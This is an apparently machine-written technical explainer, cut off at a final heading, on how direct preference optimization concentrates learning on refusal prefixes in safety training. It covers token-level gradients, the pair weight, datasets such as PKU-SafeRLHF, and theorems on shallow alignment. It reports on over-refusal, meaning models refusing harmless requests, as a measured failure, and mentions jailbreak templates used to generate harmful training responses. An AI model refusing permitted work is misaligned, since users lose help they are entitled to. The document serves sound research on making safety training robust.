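# How direct preference optimization concentrates learning on refusal prefixes

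## How DPO works and what a refusal pair contains

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen response that some judge preferred, and a rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers use DPO to make models more helpful and safer. In safety training, the chosen response to a harmful request is often a refusal and the rejected response complies, which makes the example a refusal pair.

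Refusals tend to open with similar phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't." These refusal prefixes identify a response as a refusal within a few words, and compliant responses usually start differently. Much of what a model learns from refusal pairs can therefore affect the opening words while the rest of the response changes little, a pattern researchers call shallow safety alignment. How much DPO itself contributes to this depends on how it adds up probabilities and on what the pairs contain.

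### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, given the prompt and the response so far. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

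$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of one term for each token, so a training method changes the total by changing these terms. Raising the first token's term by 2 and leaving the others unchanged raises the total by 2, as does raising twenty terms by 0.1 each.

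Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the sum most directly. The developer supplies a prompt and one response, and training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over the dataset, which is the standard cross-entropy loss (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026, *Suan*). This raises the probability of each token in the supplied response, given the tokens before it. SFT on refusals uses no rejected response.

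### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to earn high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. The best solution to that second problem has a closed form, which lets one write the reward of a response in terms of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one response. The one term that is expensive to compute depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs no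 separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log r(y^+) - \log r(y^-)\right]\right)\right], \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The chosen response is $y^+$ and the rejected response is $y^-$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the SFT model from which DPO starts. If the SFT model that produced the data is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the chosen responses. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

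The positive number $\beta$ comes from the penalty in RLHF, where a larger value holds the model closer to its reference. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, set it to 0.1, a common choice. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ in DPO on Llama-3.1, response quality collapsed at 0.01, and larger values did not predictably keep the model nearer to the reference, although the derivation suggests they should.

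The difference inside the inner brackets, called the margin, is the chosen response's log-probability gain over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as the margin grows. Each update pushes towards making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa observed this effect, called likelihood displacement, when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO on safety data.

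### A refusal pair, token by token

Suppose that a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door. The chosen response is "Sorry, I can't help with that". The rejected response is "Sure, here is how", with instructions after it. Tokenizers differ in detail, but the two responses begin roughly like this:

| Position | Chosen | Rejected | Text before the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry | Sure | the same for both |
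| 2 | , | , | different |
| 3 | I | here | different |
| 4 | can't | is | different |

The two responses first differ at position 1, where both tokens belong to the same distribution, so probability that goes to "Sorry" cannot also go to "Sure". From position 2 onwards, the contexts differ. Both responses have a comma at position 2, but the model computes a separate probability for each because one follows "Sorry" and the other follows "Sure". In a pair such as "I can't help" and "I can show you", the first differing token would come one or two positions later.

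Suppose the reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.2 and "Sure" a probability of 0.6, and training moves these to 0.8 and 0.1 while every later token keeps its old probability. The log-probability of the chosen response rises by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and that of the rejected response changes by $\log(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$, so the margin is 3.18. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.55. A margin of 3.18 that came from 32 later tokens, at about 0.1 each, would give the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine where in a response the model has changed, and finding out requires looking at each position.

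The usual instrument for this is the per-token KL divergence (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far two models' next-token distributions differ at one position:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $D_t$ is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. In the invented case, if the remaining probability shrinks evenly from 0.2 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.86 at position 1. If the later distributions have not moved, it is zero at every other position. The order of the models matters, so swapping the trained model and the reference model would change the divergence at position 1 to 0.94.

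### Where safety pairs come from

Publicly available safety datasets are much messier than the definition of a refusal pair. Crowdworkers judged the responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 samples from the AI company Anthropic. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), workers talked with models and picked the more helpful response for one part of the dataset. For the other part, they drew out harmful responses and picked the more harmful one to steer the conversation further in that direction.

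PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), another common source of safety pairs, combines human and AI judgement. It has 44,600 prompts, most of them written by models, with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. The answers come from Llama models that the team fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. The team chose not to use chat models, which usually have safety training already, so the data probably contains few polished refusals. For part of the data, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One answer can therefore win on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, and whoever trains on the pair has to decide which label defines "chosen".

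Even the harmlessness label only ranks two responses, so both may be safe or both unsafe. Kumar and colleagues had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. It rated 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Only about 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the HH-RLHF pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They found 93% agreement between the judge and people, but they tested this on 200 outputs from their own trained models, not on the datasets.

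Clean pairs are also scarce in PKU-SafeRLHF, according to the labels released with it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, collected the records in which one answer is labeled safe and the other unsafe. His splits total about 11,600 pairs out of 82,118 records, or 14%.

Few of those pairs contain a recognisable refusal. Kadadekar searched the first 120 characters of each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry, but" and "As an AI". In 1,743 test pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.2% of the safe answers and 0.5% of the unsafe ones matched. In BeaverTails, a related dataset, 5.1% and 0.6% did. If the 3.2% rate holds outside the test pairs, fewer than one in two hundred PKU-SafeRLHF records pair a stock refusal with an unsafe answer. The true share of refusals must be somewhat higher, because the search misses those worded differently, such as a short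 lecture on why the request is wrong. Still, running DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF mostly trains a preference for one ordinary answer over another, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal prefixes.

Developers who want more refusals can have people write them, use the same template sentence for every prompt, or generate them with a model. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both responses and people then label them. They acknowledge that in practice developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. Refusals often share a structure, whatever their source. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that in 256 examples checked from a safety-tuning dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, most of the refusals opened with a refusal statement and then gave a rationale.

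*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on its open language model of that name, describes preference pairs built from harmful prompts. NVIDIA generated the chosen responses by wrapping each prompt in instructions that lead a model to refuse in a suitable way. For a prompt about self-harm, for instance, a suitable response points to a helpline. The rejected responses are harmful outputs. NVIDIA obtained some with jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and others by asking directly and keeping the responses that a safety classifier flagged.

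For safe prompts, NVIDIA reversed the arrangement, using an ordinary helpful answer as the chosen response and a needless refusal as the rejected one. It generated these refusals with a prompt template instructing the model to refuse. Five open models generated candidates for both kinds of prompt. NVIDIA then drew one chosen and one rejected response at random for each prompt, so the two may come from different models and differ in style as well as content.

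In a dataset made up only of refusal pairs, "Sorry" always belongs to the chosen response, so a model can fit the data by making "Sorry" more likely after every prompt. Adding safe prompts, for which the refusal is the rejected response, prevents this because the model has to use the prompt to separate the cases. NVIDIA used these pairs to train a reward model for RLHF, and the released model does not rely on DPO, although pairs in this form would also work for DPO.

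### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test suite with safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. OR-Bench is another collection of harmless prompts whose vocabulary can look malicious.

The scoring of these tests can itself depend on refusal prefixes. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) applies a detector to responses to 913 prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench. The detector compares opening stretches of each response with a list of refusal templates and counts any close enough match as an over-refusal, regardless of what follows. It would therefore count a response that apologises and then answers in full as an over-refusal, and might miss one that withholds the answer without using a stock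 phrase.

Evidence on whether DPO raises over-refusal is mixed. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families on Alpaca and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. On average, DPO made responses to harmful prompts much safer but raised over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench. Kumar and colleagues ran DPO on three models from which others had removed the built-in safety training, using only the pairs that passed their filter, and found over-refusal on XSTest at or near zero. The two experiments used different models and different data, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to either alone. But over-refusal rose after DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kadadekar found that about one safe answer in thirty opens with a stock refusal. An abundance of refusal prefixes among the chosen responses is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for over-refusal after DPO.

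## Which tokens a DPO update changes in a refusal pair

A given margin produces the same DPO loss whether it comes from one opening token or from many later ones. The gradient affects which of these a trained model ends up with, because gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. In a refusal pair, the gradient on the model's output scores is largest at the first differing token. It is less clear whether that token dominates the whole update, because a pair has only one such position and may have hundreds of others.

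### The gradient of one pair

Write $m$ for the margin of a single pair. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[g(y^+) - g(y^-)\right], \qquad g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, start from this expression to study how the probabilities of the two responses move together. The frozen reference model affects the gradient only through $m$. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the bracket splits into one term per token:

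$$\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}).$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, here called the pair weight, scales the gradient of every token in both responses equally. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares it to an adaptive learning rate. The pair weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 0 as the margin grows.

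DPO gives every chosen token the same positive coefficient and every rejected token the same negative one. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes smaller coefficients for some rejected tokens, on the grounds that many of them have nothing to do with why the response lost and that penalising them can interfere with preferred behaviour. Even with equal coefficients, an update changes some tokens more than others, because the gradients that the coefficients multiply differ greatly in size.

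The differences are easiest to see in the logits, the scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, a formula known as the softmax. The log-probability of a particular token $a$ is then $z_a - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and it responds to a change in any logit at the rate

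$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = a] - p_v,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v = a]$ is 1 if $v$ is the token $a$ and 0 otherwise. A step that makes $a$ more likely pushes its logit up by $1 - p_a$ and pushes every other logit down by that token's own probability. All the pushes below leave out the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

### Up to the first differing token

Suppose one response begins "I can't help" and the other "I can show you", and the tokenizer splits "can't" into "can" and "'t". Both responses then begin with the tokens "I" and "can". Each of these tokens follows the same text in both responses, so it contributes the same gradient to both sums, and the subtraction cancels it. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on generating structured text such as JSON, points out that if the model gives a shared token too little probability, DPO provides no direct signal to raise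 it. In the example, the pair doesn't directly train the model to open with "I can", and the first tokens it acts on are "'t" and "show".

At the first differing token, the two responses still have the same context, and so they draw on the same distribution. Call the chosen token there $a$ and the rejected token $b$. If $\mathbf{e}_a$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of token $a$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of all the probabilities, the combined push on the logits is

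$$(\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{p}) - (\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_b.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the size of the push on each logit doesn't depend on how likely either token already is. The chosen token's logit gets a push of +1, the rejected token's logit gets −1, and every other logit gets 0.

The effect on the probabilities depends on their starting values. To a first approximation, a unit step raises the log-probability of $a$ by $1 - p_a + p_b$ and lowers that of $b$ by $1 - p_b + p_a$. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.02 and "Sure" has 0.5, these changes are 1.48 and 0.52. If "Sorry" has already reached 0.9 and "Sure" has fallen to 0.02, they are 0.12 and 1.88, so the same step mostly makes "Sure" even less likely. The changes sum to 2 in both cases because $\log p_a - \log p_b$ is exactly $z_a - z_b$. Any increase in the logit gap at this position therefore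 adds the same amount to the margin, however large the gap already is.

Yuan and colleagues prove a theorem about pairs of responses that differ in one token, with identical text before and after it. They find that the update changes nothing before the differing token and makes the chosen token more likely at that position. Their printed formula for the increase reverses the signs of the two probabilities relative to the version above, which follows from differentiating the softmax. The change cannot be negative under either formula. Their result for the text after the differing token assumes that both responses continue with the same words, which a refusal and a compliant answer rarely do.

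SFT has no rejected response to cancel the softmax term at this position, so its push on "Sorry" is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This push falls from 0.98 at $p = 0.02$ to 0.1 at $p = 0.9$, so it weakens as the model learns the opening. In DPO, the push stays at +1 and −1, and only the pair weight reduces it.

### Later tokens

After the first difference, each response has its own context, and the softmax terms no longer cancel. The push on a later token is $1 - p$ if it is in the chosen response, just as in SFT, and $-(1 - p)$ if it is in the rejected one. Both are small in magnitude where the text is predictable, and much of a response is predictable once its opening has established what kind of response it is. For example, most models would assign high probability to ", I can't" after "Sorry". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues,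 2026) bases an explanation of shallow safety alignment on this observation.

The table applies these rules to the pair about the neighbour's locked door, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, the later tokens of both responses have the same values.

| Position | Chosen token | Push | Rejected token | Push | Gain in margin per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry (0.02) | +1 | Sure (0.5) | −1 | 2 |
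| 2 | , (0.9) | +0.1 | , (0.9) | −0.1 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 3 | I (0.8) | +0.2 | here (0.8) | −0.2 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| 4 | can't (0.95) | +0.05 | is (0.95) | −0.05 | 0.005 to 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the logits in each context can move independently. It gives a range for the later positions because the pushes on the other tokens depend on how the remaining probability is spread. The lower figure applies if that probability is spread thinly over many alternatives, and the higher one if a single alternative holds all of it. The opening contributes 2 of a total of at most 2.21, or more than 90%.

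The gap between the opening and the rest is wider in the last column than in the pushes. A predictable token gets a small push, and its log-probability also responds weakly to that push, so the gain is proportional to the square of $1 - p$. A token with probability 0.9 gains a quarter as much as one with probability 0.8.

These figures describe the first step of training. The small pushes on later rejected tokens grow as those tokens become less likely. If training lowers the probability of "here" after "Sure," from 0.8 to 0.1, the push on it grows from −0.2 to −0.9. The push on a chosen token instead shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Later parts of the compliant response can therefore account for a growing share of the update, unless the pair weight has become too small by then.

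### What a margin won at the opening does to the rest

Suppose training moves "Sorry" from 0.02 to 0.9 and "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.02, and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The log-probability of the chosen response rises by $\log(0.9/0.02) = 3.81$ and that of the rejected response falls by $\log(0.5/0.02) = 3.22$, for a margin of 7.03. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair weight drops from 0.5 to 0.33. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it drops to 0.03, about a seventeenth of its initial value. This smaller weight scales the gradient on every token in the pair, including the later tokens that have not changed. In SFT, learning the opening does not scale down the gradient on later tokens.

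"Sorry" can add at most $\log(1/0.02) = 3.91$ to the margin, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The three later tokens of the refusal can add at most 0.38 in total. Lowering the probability of "Sure" has no such limit, and each tenfold drop adds another 2.3. Once a refusal is likely, any large further growth in the margin must therefore come from making the compliant response less likely.

Learning the opening can reduce learning on later tokens by an amount that depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin must reach 29.4 for the pair weight to fall to 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. Even if "Sorry" became certain, the probability of "Sure" would have to fall to about four in a trillion to produce that margin from the first token alone. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a margin of 5.9 is enough, and the example already exceeds it. At the common setting of 0.1, a model can therefore learn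 a refusal prefix well and still have about two thirds of the initial weight for learning the rest of the pair.

AdamW, the optimiser developers commonly use to turn gradients into parameter changes, also softens the effect. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, which offsets much of the shrinkage if the weights of all pairs shrink together. Learning still shifts from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones. The small-margin pairs would include those for prompts where the model has not yet learned the opening.

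Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, see the shrinking weight as a reason why DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. They write it as

$$\frac{r(y^-)^\beta}{r(y^+)^\beta + r(y^-)^\beta}, \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which equals $\sigma(-\beta m)$, and call it the effective learning rate. If the logit of the safe response has gained at least $C$ on the logit of the harmful one since the start of training, this rate is at most about $e^{-\beta C}$. They conclude that DPO stops raising the safe response's logit once it has risen a bit more than the harmful one's, when safety would call for refusals to keep getting more likely.

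In the worked example, $C$ is 7.03. With $\beta$ at 0.5, their bound on the weight is 0.03, which is almost exact. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bound is 0.50, about the same as the starting weight, and the actual weight is 0.33, so learning is far from stopped. "A bit more" can therefore mean a very large gap when $\beta$ is small.

Zhao and colleagues' derivation also treats a whole response as one choice. It gives each response a single logit, as if the vocabulary had one entry for the complete refusal and another for the complete harmful answer, whereas a real model applies a new softmax at every token. They show that learning slows as the margin grows, but not where in the response the learning occurs. Their analysis is exact for one-token responses, so it also describes the first differing token well, where the softmax terms cancel in the same way. Explaining why the opening gets more of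 the learning than the text after it requires splitting the learning by token.

### What happens to other openings

The push at the first differing token acts on only two tokens. Suppose that the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" move by equal and opposite amounts, no other logit changes, and the margin reaches the same 7.03. "Sorry" then ends at a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.9, "Sure" ends at 0.01, and all other openings together keep 0.41 of the 0.48 they had before. Some of these, such as "Here" or "To", may begin compliant answers. Raising "Sorry" to 0.9 would require more pairs whose rejected responses start with those openings, or spillover from the two tokens to the rest. Zhao and colleagues worry about such spillover, noting that DPO's updates could make responses outside the training data more likely. DPO has no term that directly penalises those responses.

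In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a formula for part of a DPO update's effect on token logits. A language model represents the text so far as a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$, and the logit of each token $v$ is the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ and the token's unembedding vector $\mathbf{W}_v$. The pushes of +1 on the logit of "Sorry" and −1 on the logit of "Sure" therefore move the hidden vector in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{\text{Sorry}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{Sure}}$, which also changes the logits of all other tokens.

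Their Theorem 7 describes how fast the log-probability of some third response $z$ changes when a model trains on a single pair. The theorem assumes that $z$ begins with neither of the pair's opening tokens. One of its terms concerns only the first tokens:

$$\left\langle \mathbf{W}_{z_1},\; \mathbf{W}_{y^+_1} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-_1} \right\rangle.$$

If the unembedding of $z$'s first token points more towards the chosen opening than towards the rejected one, this term is positive and pushes up the probability of $z$. For instance, a pair that prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" might raise the probability of "Unfortunately" and lower that of "Certainly", though this depends on the model's geometry. When the chosen and rejected responses share a prefix, the same kind of term applies to the first tokens where they differ.

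The theorem treats the opening separately, but it does not show that the opening matters most. The rest of the formula contains two sums, which pair every position in $z$ with every position in the chosen response and in the rejected response. If each response has 50 tokens, these sums contain 5,000 terms, whose coefficients can be anywhere between −2 and 2. The coefficients tend to be small where the text is predictable, for the reason given above.

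The first token's special role is also partly due to a simplification. Razin and colleagues treat the hidden vector of every context as a separate parameter that training can adjust freely. All responses to a prompt start from the same context, so they share the vector at the first position. Later contexts have their own vectors in this model, and changing one doesn't affect the others. In a real network, the same parameters compute the hidden vectors for every context.

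### From logits to parameters

Because all positions share the same parameters, the change in the logits at one position depends on the gradients from every position. Even though the gradient terms for a token in a shared prefix cancel, the update for a later position can change that token's probability.

Gradients can also cancel beyond the prefix when both responses contain the same token. "Sorry" and "Sure" are both followed by a comma, and DPO raises the probability of the first comma and lowers that of the second. *TAB-PO* notes that identical tokens in different contexts need not cancel exactly. But if the network computes the two probabilities in nearly the same way, their gradients will be similar, and the opposing updates will largely offset each other.

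Yuan and colleagues observed this in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs of responses such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". They then compared token gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. The similarity was below 0 between "positive" and "negative", and close to 1 for some of the words the two sentences shared. DPO subtracts the rejected gradient from the chosen one, so the gradients of the contrasting words reinforced each other while those of the shared words partly cancelled. A refusal and a set of instructions share far fewer words after the opening, so this cancellation probably removes much less of their later gradients.

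### One opening against hundreds of later tokens

The worked example stops after four tokens and assumes that the later ones are very predictable, but real text is less predictable. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two base Llama models gave to successive tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to what they describe as around 0.5. At 0.5, each later position adds between 0.5 and 1 to the margin per unit step, counting both responses, so two to four such positions would match the first differing token. In responses of a hundred tokens, the later positions would together add many times as much as that token. DPO often starts from a model already trained with SFT on similar responses, which makes the text more predictable and the later contributions smaller, but hundreds of them can still add up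 to more than the contribution of the first differing token.

The argument that DPO mainly changes the opening tokens depends on how updates combine across many pairs. In a dataset of template refusals, every pair trains the model at the first differing token to make "Sorry" more likely and the first word of the compliant answer less likely. The later tokens vary with the subject, and an explanation of why burglary is illegal has little in common with instructions for making a drug. Updates at the first differing token therefore add up across pairs, while updates at later tokens partly cancel because their directions are unrelated.

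Suppose the later tokens of each pair produce an update five times as large as the opening does. If the opening updates all point the same way and the later ones point in random directions, the opening's total grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the later tokens' total grows only with the square root of that number. The two totals are equal after about 25 pairs, and after 100 pairs the opening's total is about twice as large.

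Razin and colleagues prove a result of this kind for single-token responses. In their Theorem 9, each pair in the dataset raises its chosen token and lowers its rejected token after every other prompt as well as its own, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden vectors. These inner products were all positive in the three models they checked, using part of a dataset in which the model agrees or disagrees with statements. If "Sorry" is the chosen token in every pair, then every pair raises it, even after harmless prompts. Pairs that reject needless refusals, such as NVIDIA's, have the opposite effect.

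The theorem does not cover tokens after the first, and the random directions in the calculation are an idealisation. Refusals also repeat phrases after the opening, such as mentions of the law or advice to see a professional, and the updates from these phrases accumulate too. The argument is weaker when the openings vary. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where stock refusals are rare, few pairs would favour the same refusal prefix.

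### Measured gradients

A direct test would record the gradient of the DPO loss at each position in a set of refusal pairs, subtract what the two responses have in common and add up the results over many examples. Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no such measurement. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, define the size of the gradient at each position and argue that it declines along the response. Their evidence for the decline is indirect because it comes from finished models. It consists of counts of tokens that the base model still favours and KL divergences between the base model and its safety-trained counterpart.

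Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *ConfPO*, where they computed gradients token by token while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. In ten sampled sentences, most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Tokens with low probabilities had consistently larger gradients, as the $1 - p$ rule predicts. They report that their observations carry over to DPO.

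However, they grouped tokens by probability rather than position, and their data did not consist of refusal pairs. They also computed each response's gradient separately, so their measure can overstate the importance of tokens in a shared prefix, whose gradients cancel in DPO. It can also understate the importance of the first differing token when that token already has a high probability, because DPO still updates it at full strength.

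## Theorems on why later tokens receive little training signal

One reason an opening can dominate DPO training is that updates add up across many pairs. Two theories from 2026 offer reasons that apply within each response. Lyu and colleagues argue that later tokens are too predictable to teach the model much. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that later tokens no longer affect whether the response is harmful. Both theories concern safety training in general, and neither applies fully to DPO.

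### Autoregressive consistency

After "Sorry, I can't", even a model without safety training will usually go on refusing, and after "Sure, here is" it will usually go on complying. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Formally, for every response in the dataset and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model predicts each token almost with certainty:

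$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful responses. Any finite response satisfies the condition if $t_c$ is its last position, because no tokens remain to check. The assumption is therefore meaningful only when $\epsilon$ is small and $t_c$ comes early.

The first step of the proof concerns the softmax. Its Jacobian $A$ is the matrix that records how each token's probability responds to each logit, and it equals $\text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how responsive the probabilities are overall. All eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them cannot increase their sum, and

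$$\|A\|_F^2 \le \text{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2 \le 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon.$$

In other words, when one token holds nearly all the probability, a small change in the logits barely moves the distribution.

The second step goes from logits to parameters. If the constant $C$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, the gradient of a late next-token distribution is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. SFT and DPO both use log-probabilities, and the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. Each late token therefore contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. In SFT, there is one such term for each late token of the refusal. DPO has terms for both responses, scaled by $\beta$ and by a pair weight below 1, so all the late tokens of a pair together contribute less than

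$$2\beta\,(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $T$ is the length of the longer response.

Lyu and colleagues conclude from this that the early positions supply most of the gradient. Their upper bound on the late positions' contribution does not establish this by itself, because the early contribution could also be small, and they prove no lower bound for it. The upper bound also grows with the length of the response.

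At the first differing token in a pair, the pushes of +1 and −1 on the logits form a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$. If each response has 100 late tokens and the logits are equally sensitive to the parameters everywhere, the bound on the 200 late tokens falls below $\sqrt{2}$ only if the model predicts each of them with a probability above 0.99997. This bound is loose, because the push on a late token with probability $p$ has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. Using that figure instead lowers the required probability to 0.995, which ordinary prose still rarely reaches.

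### Several steps of training

The calculation so far describes the first update. Later updates could make the late tokens less predictable, which would weaken the assumption. The main theorem of Lyu and colleagues tracks this over $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. If $\epsilon_k$ is the shortfall from certainty after step $k$, it grows by at most

$$\epsilon_{k+1} - \epsilon_k = C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\,\eta\,\|\nabla L\| + \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\,\|\nabla L\|^2,$$

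where $B$ bounds the second derivative of the late distributions. The late distributions end within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the base model's if

$$K \eta\, G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \delta} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \max\left\{\frac{C}{\sqrt{2}}, \sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\right\}.$$

Here $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient, so the parameters can move at most $K\eta G$ during training. The theorem bounds the change in the late distributions by bounding this distance.

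The same limit restricts what can happen at the opening. Whatever the probabilities are, a small shift in the logits produces a shift in the probabilities that is at most half as long. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) both give this constant. If $C$ also bounds the sensitivity of the logits at the first position, the opening distribution can therefore move by at most $C/2$ times the distance travelled, which under the theorem's condition is at most

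$$0.71\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \delta} - \sqrt{\epsilon_0}\right).$$

Suppose the base model predicts late tokens with a probability of 0.99, so that $\epsilon_0$ is 0.01, and set the tolerance $\delta$ at 0.1. The limit is then 0.16. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 before training could raise it to 0.18 at most, and would still comply with most harmful requests. Teaching a model to refuse reliably takes more training than that, unless the logits at the opening are much more sensitive to the parameters than the later ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so late distributions may also stay close to the base model's in longer training, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the opening.

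The theorem's assumption that later tokens stay predictable fits DPO less well than SFT. SFT makes the later tokens of a refusal more likely, which keeps them predictable. DPO also trains the model to make the later tokens of the compliant response less likely, which makes them less predictable, and the downward push on each token grows as its probability falls.

### How predictable refusals are in practice

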